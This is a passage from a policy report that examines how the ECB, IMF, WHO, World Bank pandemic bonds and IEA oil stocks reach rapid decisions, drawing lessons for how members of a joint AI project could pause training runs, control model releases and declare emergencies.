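With seven members, as in ITER, it is about 13%. Governments influence one another, so their objections are not independent, but a large council clearly needs almost complete agreement before it starts. The UN General Assembly introduced silent votes in March 2020, with a deadline of at least 72 hours. It adopted a resolution on solidarity against COVID-19 in early April, but a Russian draft that also criticised sanctions failed because Ukraine, the United States and others objected.

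Members cannot bargain during a written vote; they can only accept or reject a finished text. If one government wants a change, the chair has to withdraw the proposal, negotiate and restart the voting period. Diplomats therefore do most of the negotiating before the vote, so its official length understates how long the decision takes.

A short deadline does not help a government decide. The delegate who receives a proposal usually needs instructions from the capital, where several ministries may have to agree, and some governments must consult their parliaments first. A government that runs out of time may object just to gain a few more days. For an AI project, a 72-hour silent vote could work for releasing an instalment from an approved budget, since capitals would already know the amount and purpose. But if the vote were on stopping a training run because of a newly discovered danger, few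 ministries would have anyone able to judge the evidence in three days. Governments that did not understand the proposal would have to either object or let it pass.

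## The European Central Bank and the IMF: decisions delegated to standing bodies

Governments that cannot judge a matter in three days can authorise another body to judge it. On 18 March 2020 the European Central Bank (ECB), which runs monetary policy for the countries that use the euro, decided to buy €750 billion of bonds, six days after its previous decision. In 1997 the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, approved a $21 billion loan to South Korea 13 days after the country said it would ask for help. Neither body had to wait for a national parliament, because its member states had delegated such decisions to it long before.

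### What governments hand over

The standard account of delegation comes from principal-agent theory, which economists developed to study relationships such as the one between a firm's owners and its managers. *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) applies the theory to international organisations. It defines delegation as "a conditional grant of authority from a principal to an agent". The grant must be limited in time or scope, and the principal must be able to revoke it.

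The contract between principal and agent can spell out each step or only the goal. If it sets only the goal, the agent has discretion over how to reach it. Discretion differs from autonomy, which is the room for manoeuvre an agent has left once the principal's controls are in place. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, for instance, chose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but constant pressure from the United States and other Security Council members left them little autonomy. An agent may use its autonomy against its principal's wishes, either by making less effort (shirking) or steering policy towards its own preferences (slippage). Supervision limits both, but it takes time and money.

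Governments accept these drawbacks for different reasons. Mark Pollack, a political scientist who studies the EU, lists several jobs that member states give to agents, including monitoring compliance and filling the gaps in vague treaties. Giandomenico Majone separates delegation that saves governments work from delegation that makes their promises believable. HeSays an agent should share the governments' goals in the first case but be free to resist them in the second. Central banks belong mainly to the second type, because a government that has promised low inflation may be tempted to break the promise before an election.

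Pollack also explains that an agent is hard to rein in if members can change its mandate only unanimously, because any member satisfied with the agent can block a change. The ECB is an extreme case, since changing its basic mandate requires a treaty amendment that every EU country ratifies. The ECB therefore barely meets Hawkins and colleagues' condition that a principal can revoke the authority it has granted.

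| Term of the contract | ECB | IMF lending |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Keep prices stable | Help members that cannot meet their foreign payments |
| Discretion | Sets interest rates and buys bonds, but not directly from governments | Sets the size, conditions and timing of each loan |
| Money available without a new vote | Creates euros | Members' paid-in quotas and standing credit lines |
| Appointment | EU leaders choose six executives for eight years; each country appoints its central bank governor | Members elect the Executive Board, which selects the Managing Director |
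| Reporting | Regular hearings in the European Parliament | Management briefs the Board; directors report to their capitals |
| Review | EU Court of Justice | The Board reviews each programme before further payments |
| Override | Treaty change | The Board can refuse a loan or dismiss the Managing Director |

### The ECB's six days in March 2020

In March 2020, the ECB's Governing Council consisted of the bank's six executives and the governors of 19 national central banks. On 12 March, at the end of a scheduled two-day meeting, it approved €120 billion of extra bond purchases for the rest of the year, on top of the €20 billion a month it was already buying. Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, then told reporters that the bank was "not here to close" spreads, the gaps between what different euro governments pay to borrow. Italy's borrowing costs rose by a one-day record, according to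 City AM's *ECB stimulus measures underwhelms investors disappointed by lack of rate cut*. The Nation's *Lagarde unveils surgical aid for growth with ECB stimulus* gives the rise in 10-year yields as 0.57 percentage points.

Lagarde tried to repair the damage straight after the press conference by telling CNBC that the ECB could use its new package flexibly to calm bond markets, according to Business Recorder. The next day the bank's chief economist, Philip Lane, promised that it stood ready to do more, Malay Mail (2020) reported. Investors were not reassured. Italy's and Greece's ten-year bond yields had both been under 1% in mid-February, and RANE's *Europe Moves to Keep Its Economy Afloat* (2020) records that they climbed to nearly 3% and 3.75%. The spreading pandemic would have pushed yields up anyway, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to Lagarde's remark.

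On the evening of 18 March the council met by teleconference and created the Pandemic Emergency Purchase Programme. The ECB (2020) announced that it would buy up to €750 billion of public and private bonds by the end of the year, more than six times the sum it had added on 12 March. In the ECB's *Meeting of 18 March 2020* (2020), Lagarde explained that she considered the first package well calibrated for its time, but nearly every euro country had since gone into full containment. The next scheduled monetary policy meeting was on 30 April, so the teleconference saved 43 days. Purchases began on 26 March, two weeks after the 12 March meeting.

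The council could move this fast because it already had nearly everything it needed. The EU treaties let the ECB buy bonds from investors without asking governments, and a simple majority of the council can approve the purchases. The ECB pays by creating euros, so no treasury has to find the money. It also had trained staff and a working system, because the national central banks had been buying government bonds in large amounts since 2015. Portfolio managers were already making purchases under the 12 March package when the council met again. The council also had recent economic analysis. The ECB's *Meeting of 11-12 March 2020* (2020) shows that Isabel Schnabel, one of the six executives, had given it a full review of financial markets at the earlier meeting.

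All members wanted a forceful response, but some doubted that it required a new programme or that the bank should loosen its own rules on purchases, according to Bloomberg's *Lagarde Faced Reservations About ECB’s Pandemic Purchase Program*. Under majority voting these doubts did not delay the proposal, though any one member could have stopped it under a silence procedure.

The EU's recovery fund, also €750 billion, took 433 days from proposal to first payment. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fund, because the ECB received bonds in return for its money, whereas the fund gave much of its money away and governments had to decide who would get it and who would repay the debt. A central bank can avoid most of that argument as long as people accept that it is conducting monetary policy.

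### The dispute over the ECB's mandate

German critics began challenging ECB bond buying in court in 2012, when the bank announced that it might buy the bonds of governments in difficulty. They argued that large purchases amount to economic policy, which the treaties leave to governments, and evade the ban on lending to states. The EU Court of Justice rejected these arguments in 2015 and again in 2018, the second time in a case about the bond-buying programme that began in 2015.

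On 5 May 2020, seven weeks after the pandemic decision, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to follow the 2018 judgment. It objected that the ECB had not shown how it weighed the programme's side effects, such as those on savers and house prices, against its monetary aim. It did not find that the ECB had illegally financed governments. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, would have to stop taking part unless the ECB supplied that reasoning within three months. The court also argued that an institution so independent of voters must keep strictly to its mandate.

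The EU Court replied three days later that it alone may declare an EU institution's act unlawful. The ECB agreed, but it allowed the Bundesbank to pass internal documents to the German government and parliament. In July the parliament said it was satisfied, and in 2021 the constitutional court rejected requests for further enforcement. The European Commission opened proceedings against Germany over the ruling and dropped them that December, after the German government formally acknowledged the primacy of EU law.

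The judgment did not cover the pandemic programme, but it could have caused legal problems for it. Both courts had relied on limits that the ECB had set for itself, and these had helped the bank to win. They included a cap on its share of any country's bonds and a rule that purchases should follow each country's share of the bank's capital. In its announcement of 18 March, which FXStreet's *ECB announces €750 billion pandemic emergency purchase programme* (2020) reproduces in part, the ECB kept the capital shares as a benchmark but said it would consider revising "self-imposed limits" that hampered its response. Loosening these rules gave it more freedom in the emergency.

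Bond purchases continued throughout the dispute, and the German ruling came more than five years after the programme began. Judicial review that slow could not delay an emergency decision, but it could still correct one afterwards, because the Bundesbank could have sold the bonds it had bought.

### Thirteen days to a loan for South Korea

The IMF's speed depends less on independence. Its 25-member Executive Board represents governments, and directors often vote on instructions from home. But the directors work full time in Washington, and the IMF's founding treaty requires the Board to function "in continuous session". In the formula for waiting times, the interval between meetings is therefore almost zero, leaving only the deadline for papers.

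For a normal loan that deadline is two weeks. The IMF's *Summing Up by the Chairman—Emergency Financing Mechanism* (1995) sets out a shorter procedure, which the Board agreed on that year after a currency crisis in Mexico. The Managing Director, who heads the staff and chairs the Board, makes the initial judgement that a country faces an exceptional crisis and tells the directors immediately. They receive a short report and regular briefings while the staff negotiate the loan's conditions. Once the staff and the country agree, the staff aim to finish the papers within about five days, and the Board can decide 48 to 72 hours later. Some directors worried that the procedure had no objective criteria for what counts as a crisis, but others replied that nobody could define one beforehand.

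South Korea's financial crisis tested the procedure two years later. The country's banks and companies had taken out large short-term loans from foreign lenders, and by November 1997 those lenders were refusing to renew them.

| Date | Step | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 21 November 1997 | South Korea announces that it will seek an IMF loan | 0 |
| 1 December | Korean officials announce a deal; the IMF denies it | 10 |
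| 2 December | Michel Camdessus, the Managing Director, arrives in Seoul | 11 |
| 3 December | The two sides agree | 12 |
| 4 December | The Board approves the loan, and the first $5.56 billion is available | 13 |
| 18 December | A second instalment of $3.6 billion is due after a review | 27 |
| 30 December | An extra $2 billion is due | 39 |

The Irish Times' *IMF arranges £37bn rescue financing for South Korea* dates the request to 25 November, which would cut the total to nine days. Either way, negotiation took almost all the time and the Board took one day. The IMF's *Press Release No. 97/55* (1997) puts the loan at more than 19 times South Korea's quota, the sum the country had subscribed to the IMF. At a press conference the day after the vote, Stanley Fischer, the deputy head of the IMF, said the first payment had been available as soon as the Board meeting ended.

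The first version of the programme did not work. Lenders continued to withdraw money, and in late December Camdessus said he would ask the Board for faster payments, alongside an agreement by foreign banks to extend their loans. The IMF announced the extra payment for 30 December. The Board could revise its quick decision within weeks because it had released only part of the money.

The IMF used the procedure for only about a dozen countries between 1995 and 2020, most of them in the Asian crisis of 1997 or the global crisis that began in 2008. During the 2008 crisis, the IMF's head, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, told IMF Survey that staff had to agree a programme in "two weeks at most". Smaller emergency loans for disasters and other shocks, which come without a full programme, were much slower. The IMF's *Streamlining Procedures for Board Consideration of the Fund’s Emergency Financing* (2020)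 reports an average of three to four months from shock to payment, and over three weeks in the fastest case, Mozambique in 2019. Much of that time passes before the Board sees any papers, and some countries wait before they apply.

In April 2020, with about 80 countries expected to ask for help, IMF staff shortened their own steps as well as the Board's. Senior managers would review a first draft in 12 hours instead of three days, and teams would use templates for standard passages. The staff proposed giving directors four business days with the final papers, and limiting the faster procedure to three months unless the directors renewed it. The directors adopted the procedure on 6 April, five days after the staff completed their proposal. The decision, as amended that July, gives the directors five business days.

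### Years to increase the quotas

The IMF is far slower when it asks members for more money. Quotas supply most of its permanent resources, and a general increase needs the consent of governments, many of which first need their parliaments' approval. In December 2010 its governors, mostly finance ministers and central bank heads, approved a doubling of quotas. The increase took effect in January 2016, 1,868 days later. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* attributes much of the delay to a five-year struggle between the US government and Congress.

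The latest increase, of 50%, has followed the same course. The staff finished their report on 27 October 2023, according to the IMF's *Sixteenth General Review of Quotas* (2023), and the governors approved the increase 49 days later. It then needed the consent of members with at least 85% of quotas. Consenting members held 36.65% by October 2024, IMF papers show, and 72.78% a year later, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The Board has extended the deadline four times, by six months each time. The fourth extension ran to 15 November 2026, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026).

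The United States can block the increase alone. It holds 17.42% of quotas, according to Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* (2026), which leaves the other members with only 82.58%. In mid-October 2026, 34 months after the governors' vote, the US Treasury was still seeking approval from Congress, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

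This delay has not stopped the IMF from lending. Its staff considered its resources adequate in October 2025, partly because most of the countries that lend to it had extended their credit lines until the increase takes effect. Members disagree for years about how much money the IMF should have, but the Board decides within days how to lend what it already has. No single member can hold up an ordinary loan. According to the US Treasury's *Quarterly Report to Congress on International Monetary Fund Lending*, the United States abstained in October 2025 when the Board completed a review that released about $600 million to Ecuador. Congress learns of the US vote after the decision and cannot stop the payment.

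### Could an AI project work this way?

The ECB and the IMF both already had resources, a fairly narrow mandate and members who could meet almost at once. A joint AI project could most easily copy the ability to meet quickly, by having a resident board. Such boards are expensive. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has complained that those of the IMF and World Bank together cost over $200 million a year. But half that amount each year for three years would be under 1% of what the Centre for Future Generations would spend on its project. Finding suitable directors may be harder than paying for them, because few ministries have the expertise to brief them. Directors who worked beside the engineers would learn quickly, though they might come to share the engineers' view of the risks.

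Resources are a greater difficulty. The ECB can create money, and the IMF gets most of its money back when borrowers repay, whereas an AI project uses up its budget and its chips become outdated. Epoch AI projects that the largest site's computing capacity will keep doubling about every ten months. At that rate, it would grow more than tenfold in 34 months, which is how long the latest IMF quota increase had been waiting by October. A reserve would let the project rent extra chips or repair a failure without a vote, but it would not keep the project at the frontier for long if each refill took as long as a quota increase.

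The mandate is harder still, because a project meant to build advanced AI, keep it safe and share the benefits has aims that conflict in everyday decisions. No single number would show whether its leaders had respected them, whereas anyone can compare inflation with the ECB's target or check whether a loan has been repaid. Even narrow mandates cause disputes, as the German court cases show. Bessent has also told the IMF to return to its core work and do less elsewhere, naming a trust that lends mainly for climate and pandemic preparedness. Hawkins and colleagues expect governments to delegate less when their preferences differ more, so members would probably refuse to delegate the AI project's broad mandate as a whole. They could instead delegate specific powers, as governments have done by letting the World Health Organization's Director-General declare an international health emergency,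 and could tie some of those powers to conditions written in advance.

The council can most safely delegate powers whose use it can undo. The ECB can stop buying bonds or sell them, though sometimes at a loss, and the IMF can withhold the next instalment. If a project's director halts a training run by mistake, engineers can restart it from the last saved copy. At the trend rate of 14 index points a year, a 12-day halt would set the project back about half a point. But nobody can recall a model's trained parameters once they are published, so the authority to release them needs more controls than the authority to halt training.

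A director with the power to stop a run might not use it, because someone whose reputation depends on the project's models has a reason to let a doubtful run continue. Members could reduce the risk of such slippage by giving a safety officer or a resident board the same power, though this would lead to some unnecessary halts.

Decisions that cannot be undone need review before they take effect, because a court ruling five years later would be useless. The IMF's emergency procedure offers a way to do this without much delay. Directors can approve a large loan within 72 hours of receiving the papers because they have followed the negotiations from the start. A project could likewise brief its board throughout a training run, so that the directors would need days rather than months to decide whether to release the finished model.

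## The World Health Organization: declaring a health emergency

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, can declare an international emergency without a vote because its member states have given its Director-General that power. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency in May 2026, 12 days after WHO first heard of an unknown illness in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). The illness was Bundibugyo virus disease, a rare form of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in the country by 17 November.

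### From notification to recommendations

The Director-General's power comes from the International Health Regulations, a set of rules that almost every country has accepted. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Notification: a government has 48 hours to assess an urgent event on its territory and another 24 to notify WHO if it might be an international emergency. WHO can also follow up reports from other sources, and the government must then give a first reply within 24 hours.
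2. Convening: the Director-General consults the affected government and calls an emergency committee of outside experts, chosen for the disease in question.
3. Advice: the committee hears the affected government, then advises whether the event is an emergency and what countries should do about it.
4. Decision: the Director-General alone decides, and may overrule the committee.
5. Recommendations: the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless he renews them. They do not bind anyone. A government that restricts travel or trade more than WHO advises must give its reasons, but it faces no penalty.

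Such an emergency is formally called a public health emergency of international concern. An event must meet three criteria: it is extraordinary, it puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease, and it may require a coordinated international response. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) applies these criteria to an Ebola outbreak. The outbreak was extraordinary because eight of the first 13 samples were positive, which suggested many undetected cases, and because no vaccine existed. It put other countries at risk because it had already reached Uganda, where two travellers with no apparent link to each other had tested positive. It required coordination because nobody knew how far it had spread.

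Amendments that took effect on 19 September 2025 added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". To qualify, an international emergency must involve a communicable disease and meet four further conditions:

- It has spread widely in several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
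- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action involving the whole of government and society.

Tedros found that the 2026 outbreak did not qualify. Governments had also discussed an alert below the level of an emergency, which would have let WHO warn countries sooner, but left it out of the final text.

The reform also requires each country to name a national authority to coordinate its obligations, according to the text published by the Council of the EU. The World Health Assembly resolution containing the *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* provides for a committee of states to oversee implementation. The amendments also create a mechanism to coordinate funding, but *Equity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2024) points out that they put few concrete obligations on richer countries to provide money or medicines. The United States rejected the amendments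 in July 2025.

### Nine declarations since 2009

The starting date in this table is the day WHO first received a report from an affected country, even if nobody had yet identified the disease. This date can be earlier than the formal notification. In 2026, for example, WHO was still following up on the official notifications from the DRC and Uganda when it published its first notice about the outbreak (WHO, 2026).

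| Emergency | First report to WHO | First committee meeting | Declaration | Days from report to meeting | Days from report to declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 12 Apr 2009 | 25 Apr 2009 | 25 Apr 2009 | 13 | 13 |
| Polio | No single date | 28 Apr 2014 | 5 May 2014 | – | – |
| Ebola, West Africa | 13 Mar 2014 | 6 Aug 2014 | 8 Aug 2014 | 146 | 148 |
| Birth defects linked to Zika | 30 Oct 2015 | 1 Feb 2016 | 1 Feb 2016 | 94 | 94 |
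| Ebola, eastern DRC | 1 Aug 2018 | 17 Oct 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 77 | 350 |
| COVID-19 | 31 Dec 2019 | 22 Jan 2020 | 30 Jan 2020 | 22 | 30 |
| Mpox | 13 May 2022 | 23 June 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 41 | 71 |
| Mpox, new strain | No single date | 14 Aug 2024 | 14 Aug 2024 | – | – |
| Ebola Bundibugyo | 5 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 14 | 12 |

The median of the seven dated cases is 71 days, but the results depend on when the count starts. Brazil first told WHO about an illness with a rash, later identified as Zika, in March 2015, and counting from then would raise the Zika figure from 94 days to 309. Polio and mpox were already circulating when WHO declared them emergencies, so no single report marks the start. But WHO had published a notice about the changing pattern of mpox in the DRC in November 2023, almost nine months before it declared the second mpox emergency.

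An emergency committee has no fixed calendar and can meet by video, so unlike a research council, it doesn't have to wait for a scheduled meeting. Yet in six of the seven dated cases, most or all of the delay came before the committee first met. The Director-General decides when to convene it, and sometimes has good reason to wait for evidence. With Zika, for instance, scientists first had to establish that the birth defects were plausibly connected to the virus.

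In 2026 Tedros declared an emergency before convening the committee. According to PHM (2026), he told member states that no Director-General had done this before. The committee met two days later and agreed with him (WHO, *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026), and the temporary recommendations followed on 22 May.

### West African Ebola, 2014

The first known patient, a small child in a Guinean village, fell ill in late December 2013. Guinea's health ministry issued an alert about an unidentified disease on 13 March 2014, and a French laboratory identified Ebola about a week later. By the end of that month, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) had called the outbreak unprecedented. In June, MSF warned that the epidemic was out of control.

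WHO's emergency committee met for the first time on 6 August, and Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared an emergency two days later. By then, countries had reported 1,711 cases and 932 deaths. Internal emails that the Associated Press published in 2015 show that senior staff had discussed a declaration in early June. They worried that the affected governments would see it as a hostile act and cooperate less. An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking later called the delays in declaring the emergency "significant and unjustifiable".

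The declaration did not quickly bring the treatment beds and staff the region needed. The UN took another 42 days to set up an emergency mission, and the United States announced a large military deployment only that week. The epidemic eventually infected more than 28,600 people and killed over 11,300.

### COVID-19 and a divided committee

On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. WHO's emergency committee met on 22 January 2020 and split almost evenly, so Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus asked it to continue the next day. Several members still thought it was too early to declare an emergency, partly because few cases had been reported abroad and China was already taking strong measures. Members also complained that they could only choose between an emergency and no emergency, and asked WHO to consider an intermediate level.

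China had reported 557 confirmed cases when the committee first met. By the time it met again on 30 January, China had reported 7,711 and 18 other countries had reported a total of 83. Tedros declared an emergency that day. Some of the increase came from wider testing, but clear evidence had also emerged that week that the virus was spreading between people outside China.

WHO's members commissioned the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response to review the handling of COVID-19. Its report, *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021), concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. An immediate declaration would have come eight days earlier than the actual one. The panel was more critical of how governments responded to the declaration. Most waited to see what would happen, and the panel called February 2020 a lost month. Many acted only after 11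 March, when Tedros described COVID-19 as a pandemic, a word that had no legal force under the regulations at the time.

### Mpox without a consensus, 2022

In May 2022, Britain reported mpox cases in people who had not travelled to the parts of Africa where the disease usually occurs. In June, when countries had reported about 3,000 cases, the committee advised against declaring an emergency. At its second meeting, on 21 July, nine members opposed a declaration and six supported one. Opponents pointed out that few patients had died and that most cases were among men who have sex with men, who might suffer stigma. Supporters thought there was still time to stop the disease from becoming established in new countries.

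Tedros declared an emergency two days later, with over 16,000 cases reported in 75 countries. He was the first Director-General to do so without the committee's backing. Because the Director-General makes the final decision, the divided committee could not block the declaration, though Tedros had still waited for it to meet twice.

The declaration did not require any government to share vaccines. Wealthier countries with supplies vaccinated people at risk, and cases there fell. The DRC received its first large delivery only in September 2024, more than two years after the declaration. By then, a new strain had caused a second emergency.

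### Late notification, reluctance and slow action

These histories contain three separate delays: the time before WHO hears of an outbreak, the time it takes to declare an emergency, and the time governments take to act.

| Outbreak | From first known illness to first report | From first report to declaration | What followed the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | 77 days | 148 days | The UN set up a mission after 42 days |
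| COVID-19 | About 3 weeks | 30 days | Most governments waited through February |
| Ebola Bundibugyo | 11 days | 12 days | After 32 days, under a tenth of pledged money had arrived |

Delays in notification often begin in a clinic, before any government has chosen to conceal an outbreak. The laboratory in Bunia, near the centre of the 2026 outbreak, tested 20 samples with a standard Ebola test that cannot detect the Bundibugyo virus, and all came back negative. Samples had to be sent to Kinshasa for a correct result. WHO called the period before confirmation a "four-week detection gap", though the dates it gives are about three weeks apart. The actual gap may well be longer, because the first known patient was probably not the first person infected.

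Committees can be reluctant to declare an emergency for reasons other than weak evidence. During the Ebola outbreak in the eastern DRC, the committee advised against a declaration three times between October 2018 and June 2019. By the last of these meetings, Ebola had already crossed into Uganda, but members thought a declaration would bring little benefit and might damage trade and travel. The usefulness of a declaration is not one of the three criteria. Mullen, Potter and colleagues (2020) compared the statements of past committees and found that the committees had applied the criteria inconsistently.

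Hoffman and Silverberg (2018), in *Delays in Global Disease Outbreak Responses*, compared the H1N1, West African Ebola and Zika emergencies. They concluded that slow international mobilisation had caused more delay than poor surveillance. Responses were faster when the disease was new, when Americans were among the infected and when the outbreak did not coincide with holidays. They did not find faster responses to outbreaks that were more severe or threatened more people. Three cases are far too few to test these explanations, and Hoffman and Silverberg offer them as hypotheses. But their findings are a reason not to assume that the most dangerous event will get the fastest response.

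### False alarms and harm to countries that report

Faster declarations would probably mean more false alarms. Critics think the 2009 H1N1 declaration was one, because most infections were mild. That June, WHO also moved to the highest level of its separate pandemic alert scale. This activated vaccine contracts that several governments had signed in advance. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated about six million people. Later estimates put H1N1 deaths worldwide at more than 150,000, so the alarm had some basis, but the response cost more than it needed to.

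The WHO has also been right at times to hold off on declaring an emergency. Between 2013 and 2015, a committee met ten times about MERS, a severe respiratory disease found mainly in the Middle East. It never advised a declaration, and MERS did not become a pandemic.

Countries that report an outbreak also risk restrictions from other governments. The Stocking panel found that nearly a quarter of WHO's members imposed travel bans or other measures beyond WHO's advice during the West African epidemic. In November 2021, dozens of countries restricted flights from southern Africa within days of South Africa announcing the Omicron variant. WHO had made no new declaration, since the COVID-19 emergency was already almost two years old. Governments were reacting to the news itself, so a slower declaration would not have protected South Africa. A country that expects such restrictions has a reason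 to report late, and the regulations offer it no compensation for reporting early.

WHO has tried to limit the damage through advice, which is also not binding. In a May 2026 statement, it told other countries not to close their borders, arguing that closures push travellers towards unmonitored crossings.

### Attaching money and duties to a declaration

The 2026 outbreak is the best available test of what a fast declaration achieves by itself. Tedros declared the emergency when laboratories had confirmed only ten cases in the DRC and Uganda. Nineteen days later, on 5 June, WHO and Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, launched a six-month plan that required $518 million (WHO, 2026).

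Donors pledged large sums, but the pledges were unreliable. In late May, pledges of almost $500 million nearly halved within days, according to The Citizen's *Funding pledges for Ebola outbreak almost halved, Africa CDC says*. Reuters' *Ebola response received less than 10% of pledges, Africa CDC says* (2026) reports that donors had pledged $910 million by 18 June, but less than $90 million had reached the affected countries. Some of those pledges were only two days old. In mid-July, *WHO says it has less than half funding needed to fight Ebola* (Farge, 2026) reported that WHO had received about 40% of its own $115 million appeal. Known infections had by then reached 1,926.

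Much larger sums came later. The G20+, a group of governments, had mobilised $2.9 billion by late September, according to an Africa CDC headline carried by allAfrica's *Emergency Funding Alone Is Insufficient to End Bundibugyo Virus* (2026). But little of it seemed to reach the people doing the work. MSF's president said in November that many responders had been left with "empty hands and empty pockets", as quoted by Cullinan (2026) in *Six Months Into Ebola Bundibugyo Outbreak, Conflict Is Biggest Obstacle To Response*.

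Funding delays and violence both hindered the response in the DRC. Armed groups attacked towns and health facilities, and in early November 1,000 people whom health workers were monitoring fled after one attack. Uganda was under the same declaration but did not face that violence, and it ended its outbreak in August, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Uganda ends Ebola outbreak following completion of 42-day countdown* (2026). Nobody can say how many cases faster payments would have prevented in the DRC, but when a declaration releases no funds, the Director-General has to appeal for them while the disease spreads.

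In 2021, the Independent Panel proposed a fund that could release $50–100 billion soon after a pandemic declaration, backed by advance commitments from governments. Governments created a much smaller Pandemic Fund in 2022, mainly to help countries prepare. The World Bank's pandemic bonds did tie payments to an outbreak, but under their own conditions rather than a pandemic declaration. Governments have found it just as hard to agree on duties. Under the Pandemic Agreement of 2025, participating drug companies would give WHO rapid access to a fifth of their production of vaccines and medicines during a pandemic emergency. The agreement cannot open for signature until governments finish an annex on sharing virus samples and the resulting benefits, and WHO (2026) reported in July that they needed more time.

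A joint AI project could give its director or safety officer the same power to declare an emergency, but its founders should first decide what a declaration would do. If engineers found a dangerous capability during training, for example, a declaration could automatically pause the run, stop any release of the model and free a fixed sum from the reserve for outside testing. Members could also commit in advance to send experts within 48 hours. None of these steps would require another vote. If a declaration only recommended a pause, each member would still have to decide whether to support it.

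The French vaccine order shows the danger of making such consequences too large. An automatic pause is less risky, since a mistaken one would delay the project by only days. Bigger commitments, such as cancelling a model or buying new computing capacity, could wait for a second decision after the tests. A lower alert level, like the one the first COVID-19 committee wanted, would let engineers ask for help before anyone was sure there was an emergency.

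The project would also have to give members a reason to report problems early. A member that hosts a data centre may fear losing work, prestige or future funding if it reports a problem there. Members could agree to share the cost of a pause and guarantee the site's funding during the investigation. Without such a guarantee, the director might hear of a problem weeks late, even if he or she could then declare an emergency within an hour.

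## Triggers agreed in advance: oil stocks, pandemic bonds and sanctions

Tedros had to judge for himself whether the 2026 outbreak was an emergency. Governments can remove some of that judgement by agreeing in advance on a written trigger, a condition that starts, permits or requires a stated action once it is met. They negotiate the trigger while nothing is urgent, so in a crisis somebody only has to establish that the condition has been met.

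Triggers differ in what happens once their conditions are met. An automatic trigger needs no further decision, which is roughly how the World Bank's pandemic bonds worked. A permissive trigger lets an executive or a board decide whether to act, as when governments release emergency oil. Under a reversed default, a measure takes effect unless members vote to stop it. UN sanctions on Iran returned this way in September 2025.

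### The pandemic bonds of 2017

After the West African Ebola epidemic, the World Bank created a facility to send money to poor countries without waiting for donors. In July 2017 it bought up to $425 million of insurance from investors through bonds and swaps. Donor governments paid the premiums, and investors would lose capital if an outbreak met certain conditions. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) gives those for a coronavirus:

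- At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- There were at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in the poor and middle-income countries that borrow from the Bank.
- Confirmed cases made up more than 20% of the total.
- More than one country had at least 20 deaths.
- Cases in the borrowing countries were growing exponentially, as calculated by AIR Worldwide, an independent modelling firm.

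| Date | Step | Days since the first report to WHO |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | WHO learns of the cases in Wuhan | 0 |
| 23 March 2020 | The outbreak reaches the 12-week mark | 83 |
| 31 March | The growth condition first holds | 91 |
| 17 April | AIR Worldwide reports that COVID-19 has met every condition | 108 |
| 27 April | The facility's steering body divides the money among 64 countries | 118 |
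| 30 September | All the money has been transferred | 274 |

The payout was the maximum for a coronavirus. The insurance had two classes, and a coronavirus could claim a sixth of the first ($275 million) and all of the second ($150 million):

0.1667 × $275 million + $150 million ≈ $195.84 million

Disaster-aid specialists harshly criticised the delay, according to ProgramBusiness' *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020). Most of the delay came from the payment conditions, which all had to hold at once. COVID-19 had far exceeded the required numbers of cases and deaths, Artemis noted, but the 12-week rule prevented any payment until 53 days after WHO had declared an emergency. The growth calculation then needed two weeks of data and three days to prepare.

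In the Bank's defence, the poorest countries, which the facility served, had only 4,653 reported cases when the conditions were met, or 0.62% of the world total. The decision came early for them, though some waited until September for the money, and the average share was only about $3 million.

The facility also had a separate cash fund, which paid out when its steering body approved a request. The fund sent $61.4 million to fight two Ebola outbreaks in the DRC in 2018 and 2019, within days of each approval. The second outbreak killed more than 2,200 people, but the insurance paid nothing because nearly all of them died in one country. The insurance, though automatic, was slower than the fund, which required a vote.

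Looser conditions would have made the insurance more expensive. Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums, and the Bank did not renew the insurance when it expired in July 2020. A joint AI project that pauses its own training has no investors to satisfy, so it can use a more sensitive trigger. It should still avoid a long list of conditions that all have to be met.

### Emergency oil stocks

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an organisation of mostly wealthy oil-consuming countries, began with a strict numerical trigger. Its founding agreement, written in 1974 after the Arab oil embargo, requires members to cut consumption, draw on their stocks and share the available oil when members lose, or can expect to lose, at least 7% of their normal oil supply. Once IEA staff find that the threshold has been reached, these measures take effect unless governments vote by a special majority to stop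 them.

Members have never activated this system. In 1979 the Iranian revolution cut the group's total supply by less than 7%, yet oil prices more than doubled. The threshold measured lost volume, but panic buying caused much of the damage. Members later adopted a looser procedure for disruptions of any size. The IEA's head consults governments, its Governing Board agrees on a total, and each country decides how to supply its share.

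IEA (2026) counts six such releases, the first during the Gulf War of 1991. The table gives the other five.

| Cause | Start of the crisis | Decision | Days | Million barrels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
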